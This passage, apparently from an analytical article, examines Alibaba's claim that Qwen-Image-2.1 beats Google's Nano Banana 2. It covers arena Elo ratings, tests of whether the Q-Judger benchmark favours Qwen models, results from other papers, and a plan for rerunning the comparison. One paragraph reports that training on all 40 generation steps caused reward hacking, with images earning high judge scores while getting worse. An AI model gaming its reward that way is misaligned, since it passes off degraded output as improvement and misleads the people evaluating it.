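People noticed an improvement too. In blind votes on an arena site, the model's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is:

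**Expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))**

A gap of 78 points means the new version should win about 61% of votes against the old one. This makes it unlikely that the training only taught the model to score well with an automated judge. However, the evaluation section doesn't name the arena, which could be the one Alibaba runs itself.

According to the report, when the team applied the training to all 40 steps of image generation, "reward hacking" set in within a few rounds, meaning that the model's pictures earned high scores even as they got worse. Training on only some of the steps slowed this down.

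It's still unknown whether Q-Judger or its data was used to train Qwen-Image-2.1 or the rewriter. Zhang and colleagues first trained the rewriter on detailed captions of well-designed images, then used reinforcement learning with a judge model that compared all the pictures made for one request. They don't identify the judge model in their method section.

Whichever model it was, the training targeted qualities that the benchmark measures. The judge scored lighting, composition, layout and detail, and the team later reported gains on the four Qwen-Image-Bench facets with the same names. With Qwen-Image-PE-9B, the lighting score rose by 11.39 points, composition by 9.12, layout by 5.95 and detail by 3.03.

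PickScore, an older model that predicts which picture people will prefer, also scored the pictures made from rewritten prompts higher, so those gains aren't just a quirk of Q-Judger. GPT-5.5 had none of this special training, yet its rewrites did almost as well as Alibaba's on both PickScore and the overall benchmark. Most of the 5.92 points therefore seem to come from giving the image model a fuller description, which any good rewriter can do.

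### Does Q-Judger prefer Qwen models?

The May results suggest that the test does not favour Alibaba. The company's best model came fifth. Q-Judger ranked another Alibaba model, Qwen Image 2512, twelfth, while the human experts ranked it eighth.

Alibaba also chose those experts, so an outside ranking is a better check. Seventeen of the 18 models from the May test have clear counterparts on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks image models by blind votes. Comparing Q-Judger's Chinese-prompt ranking with the leaderboard as it stood on 29 September gives a Spearman correlation of 0.97, even higher than the 0.92 between Q-Judger and Alibaba's own experts. (Kling Image 2.1 is left out because it doesn't appear under that name.)

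The top five models are in the same order in Q-Judger's ranking and the public vote. Among the 17 models, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is fifth in both, Qwen Image 2512 is twelfth in both, and the first Qwen Image is sixteenth with Q-Judger and seventeenth with voters. If Q-Judger strongly favoured Alibaba's models, they should have ranked noticeably higher with Q-Judger than with voters.

Other tests support this. *VIF-Bench* (2026) checks whether models can follow instructions given through reference images. Its main results used Google and OpenAI models as judges, and the overall conclusions held when a Qwen model judged instead. The Qwen judge gave GPT Image 1.5 an average of 8.93 out of 10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2511 an average of 5.61.

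*Qwen-Image-HD* (2026) used Q-Judger on prompts from outside Alibaba's benchmark. On one set, DrawBench, Q-Judger scored a version of Qwen-Image-2.0 at 53.40 and a FLUX 3 model from Black Forest Labs at 53.66. Three other automatic measures, including PickScore, gave the Qwen model higher scores.

An outside developer has also beaten Alibaba's older open models on the test. The team behind *Boogu-Image-0.1* finished developing the model before Qwen-Image-Bench came out, so it can't have tuned the model to the test. The model's best version scored 53.57 on Chinese prompts, above all four open models in Alibaba's May ranking and 0.79 points below Qwen-Image-2.1 without a rewriter.

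All this makes a large bias unlikely, but the lead over Google is less than half a point, and these comparisons couldn't detect a bias that small. They also provide little evidence about whether a model was tuned to the benchmark. Q-Judger could score Alibaba's pre-benchmark models fairly and still overrate a later one trained to produce the kind of images it scores highly.

### What outside voters prefer

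Qwen-Image-2.1 did much worse with voters than a score of 60.28 would suggest. On 29 September, about nine days after its release, it ranked eighteenth on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with an Elo rating of 1035 based on 5,213 samples. The last column below is calculated from the ratings with the formula above.

| Model | Developer | Elo rating | Expected share of votes against Qwen-Image-2.1 |
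|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1195 | 72% |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 1171 | 69% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 | 63% |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1112 | 61% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 1105 | 60% |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 1100 | 59% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Alibaba | 1088 | 58% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | 1035 | – |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | Alibaba | 1029 | 49% |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | Ideogram | 1011 | 47% |

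Nano Banana 2's 89-point lead is far too large to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis gives 95% confidence intervals of ±10 points for Qwen-Image-2.1's rating and ±8 points for Nano Banana 2's, so the two ranges are far from overlapping.

The result also addresses the part of Martindale's headline about Meta. If "Meta" meant Muse Image, which came out in July, voters preferred Meta's model by about six votes to four. Alibaba's model may still count as "competitive" despite Meta's clear lead.

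Alibaba's other main claim is well supported. Qwen-Image-2.1 was the highest-rated model with open weights, 24 points above the next such model, Ideogram 4.0 (Quality). Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0, both from July, ranked above it.

The four models that scored between 59 and 65 on Qwen-Image-Bench in May all had arena ratings of at least 1100. Qwen-Image-2.1's rating is much closer to those of models that scored between 54 and 58. This is likely either because Artificial Analysis tested it without the rewriter, so people voted on the system that scores 54.36, or because the rewriter raises the benchmark score more than it improves voters' opinion of the pictures.

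The leaderboard doesn't show which is right. It lists no rewriter and no official paid service for Qwen-Image-2.1, so the settings used to make the pictures aren't clear. A direct vote between pictures made with and without the rewriter would help settle the question.

Qwen-Image-2.1 also ranked eighteenth on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, but was closer to its rivals there. Its rating was 1074 and Nano Banana 2's was 1108, so Nano Banana 2 would be expected to win about 55% of votes between them. Qwen-Image-2.1 led Qwen Image 2.0 Pro by 58 points in editing, but by only 6 in image generation. Judging by these votes, Alibaba's main improvement since that model was in editing, which Qwen-Image-Bench doesn't test.

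Artificial Analysis's voters differ from Alibaba's experts. For editing, it combines votes from a panel recruited through Prolific, which finds participants for studies, with public votes from before 2026. Every vote on Qwen-Image-2.1's edits must therefore come from the panel. Its members choose the picture they prefer and don't fill in a checklist, so an attractive picture could win despite a small mistake that Q-Judger would fail it for.

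No rating for Qwen-Image-2.1 has surfaced on LMArena, another large voting site, and neither has a documented hands-on comparison with Nano Banana 2.0.

### Results in other papers

Several research teams have compared their own models with Qwen-Image-2.1, but mostly on other tasks, such as the prop tracking in *PROPS*.

*HiUni* (2026), from November, tested Qwen-Image-2.1 on two sets of image edits. The model averaged 6.73 and 6.92, while Alibaba's older and larger Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 averaged 7.19 and 7.17. Most of the difference came from one of the eleven categories, where the newer model scored 4.29 and 5.31 and the older one 7.48 and 7.34. Without that category, the gaps shrink to about 0.19 and 0.07.

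*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests Qwen-Image-2.1 and other open models on edits that require some reasoning. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) is closer to Alibaba's own comparison because it covers image generation. It uses Qwen-Image-2.1 as a baseline on GenEval2, the successor to GenEval. Its main purpose is to test a training method, so it doesn't establish whether Alibaba's model or Google's is better.

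### Newer versions on both sides

Google replaced Nano Banana 2.0, the rival in Alibaba's headline claim, with Nano Banana 2.1 less than three weeks after Qwen-Image-2.1 launched. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the release on 7 October in *谷歌深夜偷袭OpenAI！白菜价打赢Pro* (2026) ("Google's late-night raid on OpenAI: beating Pro at a rock-bottom price"), which describes the new model as small, cheap and better than Nano Banana Pro. Users can mark the area they want to change, supply up to 14 reference images and produce pictures at up to 4K resolution. Nano Banana 2.1 has no known score on Qwen-Image-Bench, so Alibaba's claim applies only to the older Nano Banana 2.0.

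Two days later, Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo. In *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo* (2026), gen-ai.news reports that the new version generates a picture in 8 steps instead of 40. Alibaba trained it to reproduce the slower model's results in fewer steps, a method called step distillation. The generator is the same size, but its pictures may differ, so the 60.28 score and the arena ratings don't apply to Turbo. No outside results for it have surfaced.

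### How to repeat the comparison

An outsider could rerun the headline comparison fairly cheaply, because the prompts, Q-Judger, Qwen-Image-2.1 and the 9B rewriter can all be downloaded. Only the images from Google's Nano Banana 2 cost money, and Artificial Analysis lists them at $67 per 1,000 at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Generating new images with GPT Image 2, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro as well would bring the total to $545 per language.

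A useful rerun would go like this:

1. **Generate new pictures from both models.** The tester should record the date and exact version of each model, and use both the Chinese and English prompts.
2. **Test both models with and without the rewriter.** Giving Nano Banana 2.0 the same rewritten prompts would show how much of the lead comes from the rewriter and how much from the image model.
3. **Use the right settings.** *UniEvo-VL* notes that Alibaba designed Qwen-Image-2.1 to run without guidance, a common technique that pushes a picture harder towards its prompt. For its own model, *HiUni* uses strong guidance and 100 steps on Qwen-Image-Bench, and copying those settings could give Qwen-Image-2.1 the wrong score. Zhang and colleagues generated their pictures at 2K.
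4. **Grade every picture against the original prompt.** A rewriter can add details that the user never requested or drop ones that they did. If Q-Judger saw only the rewritten prompt, it could miss this.
5. **Repeat the test with several seeds and publish the score for each prompt.** Others could then calculate the margin of error.
6. **Add a second opinion.** A judge from another company and blind human votes on some of the pictures would show whether the winner depends on Q-Judger.

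With three seeds, two languages, and both original and rewritten prompts, 12,000 pictures from Google's model would cost about $800. Alibaba's model would take much longer to make them. Martindale reports that it can make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 pictures would take one card about 100 hours, and 2K pictures could take longer. Q-Judger would also need a larger machine, since its 27 billion parameters take up about 54 GB at the usual two bytes each.
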